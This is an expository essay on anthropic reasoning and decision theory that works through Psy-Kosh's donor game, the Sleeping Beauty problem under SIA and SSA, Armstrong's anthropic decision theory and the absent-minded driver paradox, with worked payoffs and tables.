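The update to 90 per cent creates no conflict between plan and decision for an agent who reasons in this marginal way. Suppose that before the toss she expects the other nine to say yea whenever they are deciders. The expected donation is $550 if she plans to say yea too, and $130 if she alone plans to say nay. If she expects the others to say nay, planning to say nay yields an expected $700 and planning to say yea $355. In each case she prefers the same answer before and after she learns that she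 is a decider. The conflict appears only when she treats her own answer as settling everyone's, as a follower of EDT does if the ten reason alike. Such an agent compares only $910 for yea with $700 for nay, and says yea.

This is awkward for the usual argument in favour of linked decisions. The ten voters did well to count all their linked votes, but here, counting all the linked answers after the update leads to the worse plan. Armstrong (2011) based his anthropic decision theory on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected. But believing that all the deciders will answer alike doesn't settle which answer they should give, because they answer alike under both the $550 plan and the $700 plan.

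### What a decider knows and what the group learns

Several writers hold that a decider should believe the 90 per cent figure but not use it in her calculation. *SUDT* argues for this with a more extreme example. A million people wait in separate rooms while a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads is tossed. If it lands heads, everyone must choose between options H and T. If it lands tails, only one person, picked at random, must choose. Humanity survives if everyone chooses H on heads, or if the one person chooses T on tails. Anyone asked to choose should be about 99.9 per cent sure of heads, since on tails she would almost certainly not have been asked. Yet a group whose members act on this belief and choose H saves humanity only once in a thousand tries, while a group that always chooses T fails only once in a thousand. *SUDT* therefore recommends T, though it points out that a person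 who chooses T is doing so for the sake of worlds that her own evidence has made very improbable.

A side bet supports the claim that deciders are right to be 90 per cent confident of tails. Suppose the organiser also offers each decider a private bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 on tails, with any winnings going to the charity. The bet has an expected profit of 30 cents if the probability of tails is 90 per cent, and an expected loss of 10 cents if it is 50 per cent. If all deciders accept, nine of them gain 40 cents each on tails and one loses 60 cents on heads, an average profit of $1.50 for the charity. The group should therefore plan in advance for every decider to accept, which is also what deciders would do if they acted on the 90 per cent figure.

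Others deny that those asked to decide have learned anything relevant. In the marble discussion, a commenter argued that the probability of "green" should be 1 for either bucket, because someone is certain to draw a green marble and only those who do will vote. The fact that a particular member drew green is irrelevant to a group planning its vote. Psy-Kosh replied that her own green marble is still evidence for her, and that odd payout rules may change what she should do but can't "magically change my epistemology".

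The commenter's example had only two marbles. One was always green, and the other was green if the coin landed heads and red if it landed tails. Drawing red therefore reveals that the coin landed tails. Someone who draws green should give heads a probability of two-thirds, because green was certain on heads and had only an even chance on tails. The two writers agreed on that figure for ordinary purposes, and they agreed that a group writing instructions for the holders of green marbles should use one half. By the end, both said it was hard to tell what they still disagreed about.

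An outsider's view of the ten donors shows how both can be right. Suppose each donor is behind a door, the deciders hold rocks, and an outsider who must choose for everybody opens one door at random. If she finds a rock, the probability of tails is 90 per cent, and she should say yea and expect $910. If she finds none, the probability of heads is 90 per cent, and she should say nay. This policy averages $805, more than either fixed answer. But suppose a host who knows where the rocks are always opens a door with a rock behind it. The outsider would then see a rock however the coin landed, so heads and tails are still equally likely for her and she should say nay. In the donors' game, too, only people with rocks choose. On tails, nine people are rightly confident of tails and one is misled. On heads, the only decider is misled.

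If the belief is right but acting on it goes wrong, either the belief or the way of acting on it might have to change. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to giving up the belief. It answers critics who reject certain ways of updating on one's own position because they work badly with EDT. It allows that someone might attack these updates as bad reasoning about the world, but says this would take a separate argument, because poor results under one decision theory don't show it. This seems right about the donors. The $910 figure was wrong, but that is no reason to tell a decider who wants to know how the coin landed that heads and tails are equally likely.

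### Drawing one answer by lot

The organiser can change the rules so that a decider really does have less influence when the coin lands tails. On tails he still makes nine people deciders, but he then draws one of their answers by lot and ignores the other eight. A decider gives tails a probability of 90 per cent, but on tails her answer has only a 1 in 9 chance of counting. The probability that the coin is tails and her answer counts is therefore 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1, the same as the probability that it is heads and her answer counts. So if she supposes that her answer counts, heads and tails are equally likely again, and she should prefer nay.

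This time CDT reaches the planned answer on its own. If she switches from nay to yea, she adds $300 to the donation with probability 0.1 and removes $600 with probability 0.1, an expected change of −$30 whatever the other deciders say. Divided responsibility gave $110 for yea and $140 for nay, also a difference of −$30, so under the lottery it correctly measures the expected effect of her answer.

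Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, analyse a bet with a similar structure. Three players who share their winnings each get a hat in the dark. Each hat is equally likely to be white or black, so the probability that they don't all match is 3/4. A bookmaker sells the group a bet that pays $4 if the hats don't all match, for the fair price of $3. The lights go on, and each player sees the others' hats but not her own. The bookmaker now offers to buy the bet back from any one player for $2. At least one player will see two hats of the same colour, and for her the probability of a mismatch has fallen to 1/2, so $2 looks fair. But if she sells, the group loses $1 overall, whatever colours the hats are.

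Suppose that every player who sees a matching pair would offer to sell. If the hats don't all match, only one player sees such a pair, and the bookmaker is sure to deal with her. If they do match, all three players offer and he picks one at random, so her chance is 1 in 3. Given that he takes her offer, the probability of a mismatch is ½ ÷ (½ + 1/6), or 3/4. She would be selling a bet worth $3 for $2. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that her degree of belief is one half but that she should not bet at the corresponding odds. In a sequel, *Bets on hats* (2011), they trace the apparent sure loss to reading probabilities as betting rates while ignoring strategic considerations.

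Their 1 in 3, like the 1 in 9 of the lottery, is an ordinary chance of being the person whose choice takes effect, not a measure of how much credit or blame a player deserves. In the hats game, if the other two players would come forward, a player who sees a matching pair raises the group's expected winnings from $0 to $1 by staying put, since the others will make the profitable sale for her and she avoids the losing one. Coming forward every time is therefore not an equilibrium, so strategic reasoning alone rules it out. Psy-Kosh's donors, by contrast, must be unanimous and are penalized if one of them breaks with the others, so the bad answer can remain an equilibrium.

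### A correction that depends on the others

Whether division explains the donors' mistake depends on what the undivided sum represents. The decider's arithmetic is correct for a game in which the organiser makes a separate donation for each decider, giving $1,000 on tails or $100 on heads for each yea, and $700 for each nay. In that game, the plan of saying yea would bring in $9,000 on tails and $100 on heads, an average of $4,550, while nay would average $3,500. The expected number of deciders is five, so these averages come to $910 and $700 per decider, the same figures that tempted her to say yea. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post diagnosed the green rooms in the same way, saying that the agent had implicitly assumed "that he has his own game".

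The update gives tails nine times the weight of heads because tails has nine times as many deciders. That weighting suits the private side bets, which pay out once for each decider. But the main donation is made only once however many people decide, so if the deciders use the full weight, nine people each count the same $1,000. Dividing by nine removes the excess. To this extent division does identify the error, and lackofcheese, who rejected Armstrong's wider claim about probabilities, granted that it gives the right answer in this problem. But division corrects a count of donations, and a donor who cares only about the charity has every reason to make that correction, even if she has no notion of responsibility.

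The correction also fails when the others will not answer as she does. Suppose the other nine have already submitted sealed answers of yea, which count only if they become deciders. The last donor then learns that she is a decider. If she still divides by nine on tails, she gets $110 for yea and $140 for nay, so she says nay and cuts the expected donation from $910 to $70. Ann made the same mistake at the mine. The adapted Shapley value would avoid it, because the last donor's answer is the only one not yet fixed.

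A goal-only theorist can treat both cases the same way, by comparing whole plans and varying only the answers that depend on her choice. If all ten answers depend on it, yea yields $550 and nay yields $700, so she says nay. If only her own does, yea yields $550 and nay yields $130, so she says yea. She doesn't divide anything in either comparison, though followers of CDT and UDT will still disagree about how many answers depend on her choice.

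## Sleeping Beauty: when probability and responsibility cannot be told apart

In the donors' game, by ordinary probability theory, a decider should be 90 per cent confident of tails. But philosophers disagree about the probability in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and a difference in probabilities can offset a difference in how an agent counts her share of a joint result.

Adam Elga was among the first to publish the problem, in 2000. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. She knows all this in advance, but every awakening feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

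In Nick Bostrom's "incubator" version, the subjects don't exist until after the coin toss. A machine tosses the coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person wakes and, like Beauty, must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

### One half or one third

"Halfers", who answer one half, mostly follow the philosopher David Lewis. On Sunday, Beauty gave heads a probability of one half. She knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking and has no reason to change that probability.

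The "thirders" answer one third. If the researchers ran the experiment 100 times and the coin landed heads 50 times, Beauty would wake 150 times, and only 50 of those awakenings would follow heads. Elga's second argument starts from the fact that the researchers wake Beauty on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening. If someone told her it was Monday, she should give heads one half, because nobody would have tossed the fair coin yet. Waking on Monday with heads is therefore as likely as waking on Monday with tails. If the coin landed tails, she can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so those two awakenings are equally likely as well. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and only one involves heads.

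Each answer follows from a general rule for reasoning about one's own position. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer gives each possible world in which she could exist the same probability an outsider would, then treats herself as a random member of some group within that world, called her reference class. If the class consists of all Beauty's awakenings, heads keeps its probability of one half, and Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails get a quarter each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer gives a possible world more weight the more observers in her situation it contains. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes this as treating a person's existence as evidence for the hypotheses that make her existence more likely. Tails produces twice as many awakenings as heads, so it gets twice the weight, and heads gets a probability of one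 third.

Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. If Beauty uses SSA and learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to ½ ÷ ¾, or two-thirds, even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. If tails meant a thousand awakenings, learning that it was the first day would make her 99.9 per cent sure that a fair coin was about to land heads. Bostrom objects to SIA with the case of a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between the theories, but the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, since by SIA the larger universe is almost certainly the real one.

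Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thought Beauty's case arguably showed that we should accept SIA, but the dispute is still open. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, calls the thirder answer dominant but defends one half, and accepts that Beauty should then give heads a probability of two-thirds once she learns it is Monday. With Elga's Monday-evening toss, he argues, Beauty has the extra information that the coin has not yet been tossed. He moves the toss back to Sunday, assigns a half to Monday with heads and a quarter to Monday with tails, and gets two-thirds. But a thirder would reject those starting figures, so the calculation can reassure halfers but gives thirders no reason to change their minds.

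Berry Groisman's illustration, which Zhang also discusses, suggests the two sides may be answering different questions. After each coin toss, an experimenter puts one green ball in a box for heads or two red balls for tails. He puts in a green ball after half of the tosses, but someone who draws a ball from the box after many tosses gets a green one a third of the time.

### Four prices for one ticket

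Bets seem like a good way to find out what a person believes. In the version Armstrong uses, Beauty can buy a ticket each time she wakes that pays out if the coin landed tails. Let the prize be $1 and the price x, and suppose that any profit or loss goes to a charity she supports. If she buys a ticket every time she wakes, the charity loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, when she buys two tickets.

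The highest price she should accept depends on her probabilities and on how much of the tails result she attributes to a single decision. Under total responsibility she counts the result of both tickets, and under divided responsibility she counts half of that, which is the result of one ticket. She breaks even at the following prices.

- SIA with total responsibility: 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 0, so x = 4/5.
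- SIA with divided responsibility: 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 0, so x = 2/3.
- SSA with total responsibility: 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 0, so x = 2/3.
- SSA with divided responsibility: 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 0, so x = 1/2.

If Beauty plans on Sunday how to raise as much as possible for the charity, a plan to buy at price x is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1 − 3x/2. She should therefore plan to buy at any price below two-thirds of a dollar (about 67 cents). A Beauty who combines SIA with total responsibility will pay 75 cents, which costs the charity an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. She counts the extra awakening on tails twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. A Beauty who combines SSA with divided responsibility makes the opposite mistake of not counting it at all. She refuses a ticket at 60 cents, although buying would bring the charity an average of 10 cents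 per experiment.

Suppose the organiser still offers a ticket at every awakening, but on tails he cancels one of the two purchases, so that only one ticket counts per toss. All the break-even prices then fall.

| | One ticket per awakening | One ticket per toss |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, total responsibility | 80 cents | 67 cents |
| SIA, divided responsibility | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| SSA, total responsibility | 67 cents | 50 cents |
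| SSA, divided responsibility | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Plan made on Sunday | 67 cents | 50 cents |

Whether Beauty would pay 67 cents or 50 cents therefore doesn't show whether she is a thirder or a halfer. Under each set of rules, SIA with divided responsibility and SSA with total responsibility give the same price, which is also the price in the Sunday plan.

### What Beauty's choices can reveal

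Armstrong generalised this agreement. In his 2012 report *Anthropics*, he argued that writers on these problems had overemphasised probabilities and neglected other factors, such as whether copies regard their decisions as linked. In the 2014 thread, he stated that an agent who uses SIA and divides responsibility will always make the same decisions as one who uses SSA and takes total responsibility.

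The reason is the same cancellation that reconciled the donors with their plan. SIA gives extra weight to worlds with more observers, and dividing the payoff among those observers cancels that weight. The result is the same sum that an SSA agent with total responsibility calculates, up to a constant factor. For Beauty that factor is 1.5, the average number of awakenings per experiment.

If Armstrong is right, an onlooker who knows Beauty's goals still can't infer her probabilities from her bets without also knowing how she counts responsibility. The usual practical argument for having consistent probabilities is that an agent without them will lose money needlessly. That argument can't tell the two kinds of agent apart either, because they win and lose exactly the same sums. Armstrong concluded that it makes no difference whether the probability of heads is "really" a half or a third.

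Another commenter replied that probabilities describe what a person expects to see, whether or not she has a bet to make. Beauty can ask how likely she is to see Monday if she looks at a calendar. Armstrong answered that such expectations become unclear once people can be copied. If two identical copies of you will soon merge into one, do you now have a 50 per cent chance of dying? The question is hard, but it has little bearing on the original problem, in which one woman wakes on one or two ordinary days and the calendar shows a definite date. Beauty's purchases don't show what she believes, but it doesn't follow that she has nothing to be right or wrong about.

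A similar equivalence holds when the choice of decision theory replaces the assumption about responsibility. A follower of CDT who uses SIA counts only the ticket in front of her and will pay 67 cents, and a follower of EDT who uses SSA counts both tickets and will pay the same. Armstrong holds that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions. Selling a ticket at every awakening is an example of an "additive" game, in which the payoffs from different awakenings add up and no choice affects a later awakening. Conitzer (2015) proved in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in such games a thirder who follows CDT always achieves the best expected payout as judged beforehand, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't.

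Conitzer warns against judging beliefs by payouts, so this result may not support one third. The philosopher James Shaw had devised a game in which a halfer averages $250 and a thirder $200. Conitzer answered with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of the other days, and each time presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right today raises her payout from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises it from nothing to $100. A follower of CDT therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Nobody disputes her probability of a third for each day.

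He then adds a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the game just described, and on tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty with the correct probabilities still presses Right. A Beauty who wrongly believes that tails is 99 per cent likely presses Left and earns more, but only by luck.

The difficulty in such games is coordination, as it was for the donors, who had two self-supporting answers. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the strategies that a thirder following CDT has no reason to change are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the expected payoff calculated before the game. The best plan meets these conditions, but worse plans can too. The LessWrong post *cdt edt udt* likewise treats the best plans under UDT as only some of the policies that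 CDT with SIA allows, because UDT also coordinates the agent's choices.

### Three rooms and a sign

lackofcheese tried to refute the equivalence with a case in which Armstrong's two pairings recommend different things. A machine tosses two fair coins. If both land heads, it creates a Beauty in each of three rooms. Otherwise it creates only one, in Room 1 after heads and tails, in Room 2 after tails and heads, and in Room 3 after two tails. A sign in each room truthfully rules out one of the other two rooms, picked at random. Each Beauty then chooses coupon A or coupon B for her favourite charity, and the coupons pay only if all the Beauties choose the same one.

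| | Two heads (three Beauties) | Any other result (one Beauty) |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon A | $12 | $0 |
| Coupon B | $6 | $2.40 |

Suppose a Beauty reads "This is not Room 3". She could be in Room 1 or Room 2 after two heads, in Room 1 after heads and tails, or in Room 2 after tails and heads. Under SIA these four positions are equally likely, so two heads has a probability of one half. Three Beauties share the decision in that case, so she divides its payoff by three. Coupon A is worth 1/2 × 1/3 × $12 = $2.00 to her, and coupon B is worth 1/2 × 1/3 × $6 + 1/2 × $2.40 = $2.20, so she chooses B.

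lackofcheese reasoned that, under SSA, the sign rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely results, so the probability of two heads is one third. Under total responsibility, A is worth 1/3 × $12 = $4.00 and B is worth 1/3 × $6 + 2/3 × $2.40 = $3.60. This Beauty chooses A, and the equivalence fails.

Armstrong replied that the SSA probability of two heads is one quarter. Before the Beauties open their eyes, each of the four results has a probability of a quarter, and the quarter for two heads is divided into a twelfth for each room. The sign then rules out one of those twelfths and the whole quarter for two tails. That leaves 2/12 for two heads and 2/4 for the other results, or odds of 1 to 3. Coupon A is now worth $3.00 and coupon B $3.30, the same ratio as $2.00 to $2.20, and both agents choose B.

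lackofcheese objected that the Beauties learn the rules of the experiment only after they have opened their eyes. A Beauty who knows from the start that she isn't in Room 3 could leave its occupant out of her reference class before doing any sums, and she would then get one third. Her probability would depend on the order in which she took in the same facts. Armstrong agreed. He called this "the old reference class problem" and said it was why he had preferred SIA when he still thought such probabilities meaningful.

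The class can be narrower still and include only those who read the same words. After two heads, there is a 3 in 4 chance that at least one Beauty reads "This is not Room 3". The chance is 1 in 2 after heads and tails or tails and heads, and zero after two tails. The probability of two heads is then 3/7.

| SSA reference class | Probability of two heads | A is worth | B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
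| Every Beauty created | 1/4 | $3.00 | $3.30 |
| Beauties in Rooms 1 and 2 | 1/3 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| Beauties who read this sign | 3/7 | $5.14 | $3.94 |

Under SIA the answer is one half whichever reference class she uses. A planner who knew the rules before the toss would prefer B, which brings the charity an average of $3.30, compared with $3.00 for A. So an SSA agent who takes total responsibility chooses B only if her class includes every Beauty.

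Armstrong's way to keep the equivalence with a smaller class was to change the divisor. If only the two Beauties in Rooms 1 and 2 are in the class after two heads, the SIA agent can divide by two. A is then worth $3.00 to her and B $2.70, in the same proportion as $4.00 and $3.60. But both agents now choose the coupon that the planner would reject. lackofcheese asked how only two agents could be responsible for a decision that three plainly share.

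The charge of triviality, that Armstrong could rescale the worlds by any number he liked, is strongest here. The odds of two heads are 1 to 1 under SIA and 1 to 2 under SSA with the smaller class. Dividing the payoff for two heads by two must turn one agent's ranking into the other's, because two is the ratio between their odds. An agent has an independent reason to divide by the number of people who share a decision, as the ten voters did, but not by the size of a reference class, unless the class contains exactly those people. Psy-Kosh's donors also fail this condition if the class is all ten of them, since either one or nine decide.

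When another reader asked whether the equivalence needs the reference class to be exactly the set of agents responsible for the decision, Armstrong agreed that it holds only for a suitable class. He said he had simplified because his report was meant to show that anthropic probabilities aren't enough on their own. So the two pairings don't always agree, but they do in Beauty's case, because the awakenings in the natural reference class are also the ones that share the decision. Nobody can tell from the price she pays for a ticket whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

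### From responsibility to welfare

Armstrong's solution was to stop assigning such probabilities. His anthropic decision theory uses only the outside probabilities, the agent's goals and the connections between decisions. He calls such a connection a "linking" and defines it as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if agents who believe in it then decide in a way that makes it true. Two identical Beauties will decide alike even if they believe they will decide differently, so only the belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that assumption.

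Agents can decide alike without being identical. Suppose each Beauty has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value the ticket at 5 cents more. A Beauty who likes the colour can then tell herself apart from one who doesn't, but both can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below 67 cents or above 72 cents. The number who share a decision can therefore be larger than the number in the same state of mind, which was the difficulty with Armstrong's divisor in the three rooms.

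The theory has no term for responsibility. If Beauty wants to raise money for a cause, or cares about the total welfare of her copies, she adds up the tickets that the linked decisions will buy and pays up to 67 cents for each. If she cares about their average welfare, a ticket at price x loses her x on heads and gains her an average of 1 − x on tails, so she should pay no more than 50 cents. In the incubator version, no earlier Beauty exists to make a plan, so Armstrong adds a principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. The new copies should therefore choose as an original Beauty would have planned for them.

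Dividing by two still gives 50 cents, but for a different reason. Under divided responsibility, Beauty halved the gain because she had only half the credit for it. Here she halves it because she thinks two people with a dollar each are no better off, on average, than one person with a dollar. A Beauty who cares about the charity has no such reason, since the charity receives both dollars. No ordinary concern for the copies would lead her to pay 80 cents, because she would have to value each copy's dollar twice as much whenever there were two copies.

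This is a gain for the goal-only view, because the theory removes a number that had seemed to be a free choice and gives one price for a given goal. But a choice about whose welfare to average replaces the choice of reference class. Suppose Beauty also cares about n other people, who are unaffected by the bet but count towards the average. Her highest price is then 2(1 + n) ÷ (4 + 3n) dollars. This is 50 cents when n is 0 and about 65 cents when n is 10, and it approaches 67 cents as n grows. Armstrong himself compares enlarging the reference class under SSA to enlarging the population whose welfare an average utilitarian averages.

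An arbitrary reference class may be less of a problem when it reflects Beauty's preferences than when she uses it to work out how the coin landed, because people can have different preferences without anyone being mistaken. Still, some preferences are odd. Armstrong applies his theory to the doomsday argument, which uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose events X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of happening, and X would make humanity's total population ten times as large. An average utilitarian can choose a ticket that pays $1 if X happens or one that pays $1 if Y happens. She should value the Y ticket 5.5 times as highly, because it can pay out in a world with fewer people to share the dollar. Her choice looks like fear of extinction, although she thinks extinction is no more likely to be near than anyone else does.

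If Beauty is selfish, the price she should pay depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose the incubator creates Beauty and an exact duplicate, Snow White, on tails, and one of the two at random on heads. Each now buys a ticket for herself. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses x with probability 1/4, when the coin lands heads and she is the one created, and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so she should pay up to 67 cents. If she also counts a lone Snow White as herself, because the two are psychologically identical, she loses x with probability 1/2 and should pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and *Where do selfish values come from?* also suggests that it may raise as many hard problems as altruism.

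The answer to the presumptuous philosopher problem depends on the same choice. Armstrong says an altruist who cares about total welfare can bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, since that many copies would share in a win there. He argues that a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. A reader of another LessWrong post, *Anthropics*, objected that most philosophers in the larger universe have no counterpart in the smaller one. Even odds follow only if the philosopher counts whoever takes his place in the smaller universe as himself.

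Beauty might also have a goal that isn't a total or an average. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), she maximises the growth rate of her wealth, and her strategy is the same whether she chooses it on Sunday or on waking. Suppose she can stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. Tails multiplies her wealth by 1 + f twice, and heads multiplies it by 1 − f once. The average logarithm of her wealth is highest when f is one third, which is also the right stake for someone who makes a single bet and is two-thirds sure of tails.

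Goals alone don't determine what Beauty should do, however. She must also decide whether the purchase she makes in her other awakening counts as part of what she is choosing. Armstrong admits that a causal theorist could object to his principle for selfish agents, because it seems to build in evidential reasoning. He presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory.

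*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the Sunday plan as the test. The post finds no principled objection to an agent taking account both of evidence that favours a world and of the other agents in that world who decide as she does. For Beauty, this means combining SIA with total responsibility and paying up to 80 cents. The post also allows an agent to commit to a policy she would not otherwise follow, so on Sunday Beauty could still bind herself to refuse any price above 67 cents. If she has made no such commitment, anyone who calls her purchase at 75 cents a mistake must explain why she should keep to the plan she would have made. The charity's average loss of 12.5 cents is a strong reason to have made a commitment, but followers of EDT and UDT disagree about whether it is also a reason to act as if she had made one.

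## The absent-minded driver and the calculator bet: counting one influence twice

The Beauty who combined SIA with total responsibility paid too much for her tickets because she counted her second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. Her choices couldn't affect how often she woke, but in the absent-minded driver, a puzzle by two economists, the agent's choice also determines whether he faces a second decision.

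Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second junction (payoff 4). If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

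Any plan he makes must therefore treat both junctions alike. A plan of always leaving is worth 0 and a plan of always continuing is worth 1. To get home he has to do different things at the two junctions, and he can only manage that by chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

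4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction is nearly as good, at 1.25. An agent with no opponent rarely gains by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result of Isbell's, that such an agent can gain only if it may meet the same decision twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

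Isbell thought of such an agent as an organisation whose members share one interest and act at different times on the same instructions. On that reading, a different member acts at each junction, and the trip is a shared choice like those of the voters and donors.

### What the driver can work out at a junction

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan and comes to a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so under SIA the odds are 3 to 2 that he is at the first. More generally, if he continues with probability p, the odds are 1 to p.

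If he follows CDT, he considers only what he does at this junction and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. At the first junction, leaving yields 0 and continuing yields 4(1 − p) + p, so continuing gains him 4 − 3p. At the second junction, continuing yields 1 when he could have had 4, so it loses him 3. His expected gain from continuing is

[(4 − 3p) − 3p] ÷ (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p).

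This is zero when p is 2/3. The numerator is the slope of the plan's value, so SIA weights and marginal contributions together give him the same p he planned in the bar. At that point leaving and continuing are each worth 8/5 to him. The LessWrong article *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that this leaves it unclear how he gets from being indifferent to continuing two times in three.

Suppose instead that he treats his decision as fixing what he does at both junctions, but still uses the odds of 1 to p for where he is now. If he is at the first junction, a small increase in p now changes the value of the trip at the rate 4 − 6p, because it makes him more likely to drive past the second exit as well. If he is at the second junction, the rate is −3, as before. The weighted sum becomes

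[(4 − 6p) − 3p] ÷ (1 + p) = (4 − 9p) ÷ (1 + p),

which is zero when p is 4/9. A driver who continues with that probability can expect 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 under the best plan. The loss from driving past the second exit should contribute −3p to the sum. Here it contributes −6p, because he counts it once as a later effect of deciding at the first junction and again as the immediate effect of deciding at the second. He therefore leaves the motorway too readily.

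A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* tried a more thorough version, in which the driver's belief about where he is depends on the plan he is considering. The driver then maximises (8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. The commenter concluded that the formula counts the payoff of a trip past both junctions twice, once for each decision, although the driver receives it only once.

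Halving the payoff of every trip that passes both junctions doesn't solve the driver's problem, although the same kind of division worked for the donors. The driver would then maximise (4p − 3p²) ÷ (1 + p), and the best p is still about 0.53. The donors could ignore the expected number of deciders because it was the same whichever answer they gave. The driver's expected number of junctions is 1 + p, which depends on his choice, so dividing by it distorts the comparison between values of p.

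Leaving the payoffs whole and changing the belief does work. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), reports an observation by Grove and Halpern about a rule that works like SSA. The driver takes the probability he gave each complete trip in the bar and splits it equally among the junctions on that trip. The value of a plan at a junction then equals its value in the bar, 4p − 3p², so he again chooses p = 2/3. But if he combines these beliefs with marginal contributions, he underweights the second junction and continues with a probability of about 0.74.

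| Belief at a junction | What he counts | Probability of continuing | Value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | This junction only | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| SIA, with the odds held fixed | Both junctions | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| SIA, with the odds changing with the plan | Both junctions | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| SSA | Both junctions | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| SSA | This junction only | 0.74 | 1.32 |

### Whether he controls the other junction

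Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because two plausible principles seem to conflict. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan shouldn't need to review it unless he gets new information or his preferences change, and the driver always knew he would come to a junction. The second is that an agent should always do what has the highest expected payoff given his beliefs. The conflict is sharpest if the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to keep going, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving looks worth 2. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he must be at the first junction, where leaving is worth 0.

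In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry denied any paradox or inconsistency. They argued, as Piccione and Rubinstein quote them, that a driver at one junction can determine the action only there, not at the other junction, "where he isn't". He also knows that he will reason the same way at both. This is the marginal calculation that gives 2/3. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), they add that, in general, the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the moment of acting.

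The note also explains how the driver's beliefs can change even though he has learned nothing unexpected. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical junctions. At the start, the passenger thinks the chance of driving past both is 1/4. At a junction he puts it at 1/3, because he may already have passed the first. He can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. He should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy it at a junction, where it gains $3.33 on average. Buying at every junction earns an average of $5 per trip. The tickets pay off once per junction, like the deciders' side bets, so the SIA belief is the right one to bet on. The driver's payoff, however, comes only once per trip.

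Piccione and Rubinstein weren't persuaded that Aumann and his colleagues had found the only correct way to reason. Aumann and his colleagues had said that it would take a mysterious psychic process for the driver to control an action at another junction. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process could lead him to think that changing his action now is a one-off event, and no evidence of what he will do when exactly the same circumstances recur. This is another form of the disagreement between CDT and EDT. In their original paper, they wrote that both assumptions have some intuitive appeal and neither is universally valid, but that the driver should obviously commit to the best plan beforehand.

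The reply also describes a case in which the driver does have power over the later junction. A program chooses his action at each junction, but each time he can erase the program and continue with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program continues with probability 2/3 and the driver assumes he kept the program at any earlier junction, keeping it seems worth 1.6, and switching to a probability of 1/3 seems worth 1.8. But if he would always switch, he can only face this choice at the first junction, where switching is worth 1 and keeping the program is worth 4/3. His calculation in favor of switching depends on assuming that he made a different decision earlier on the same evidence.

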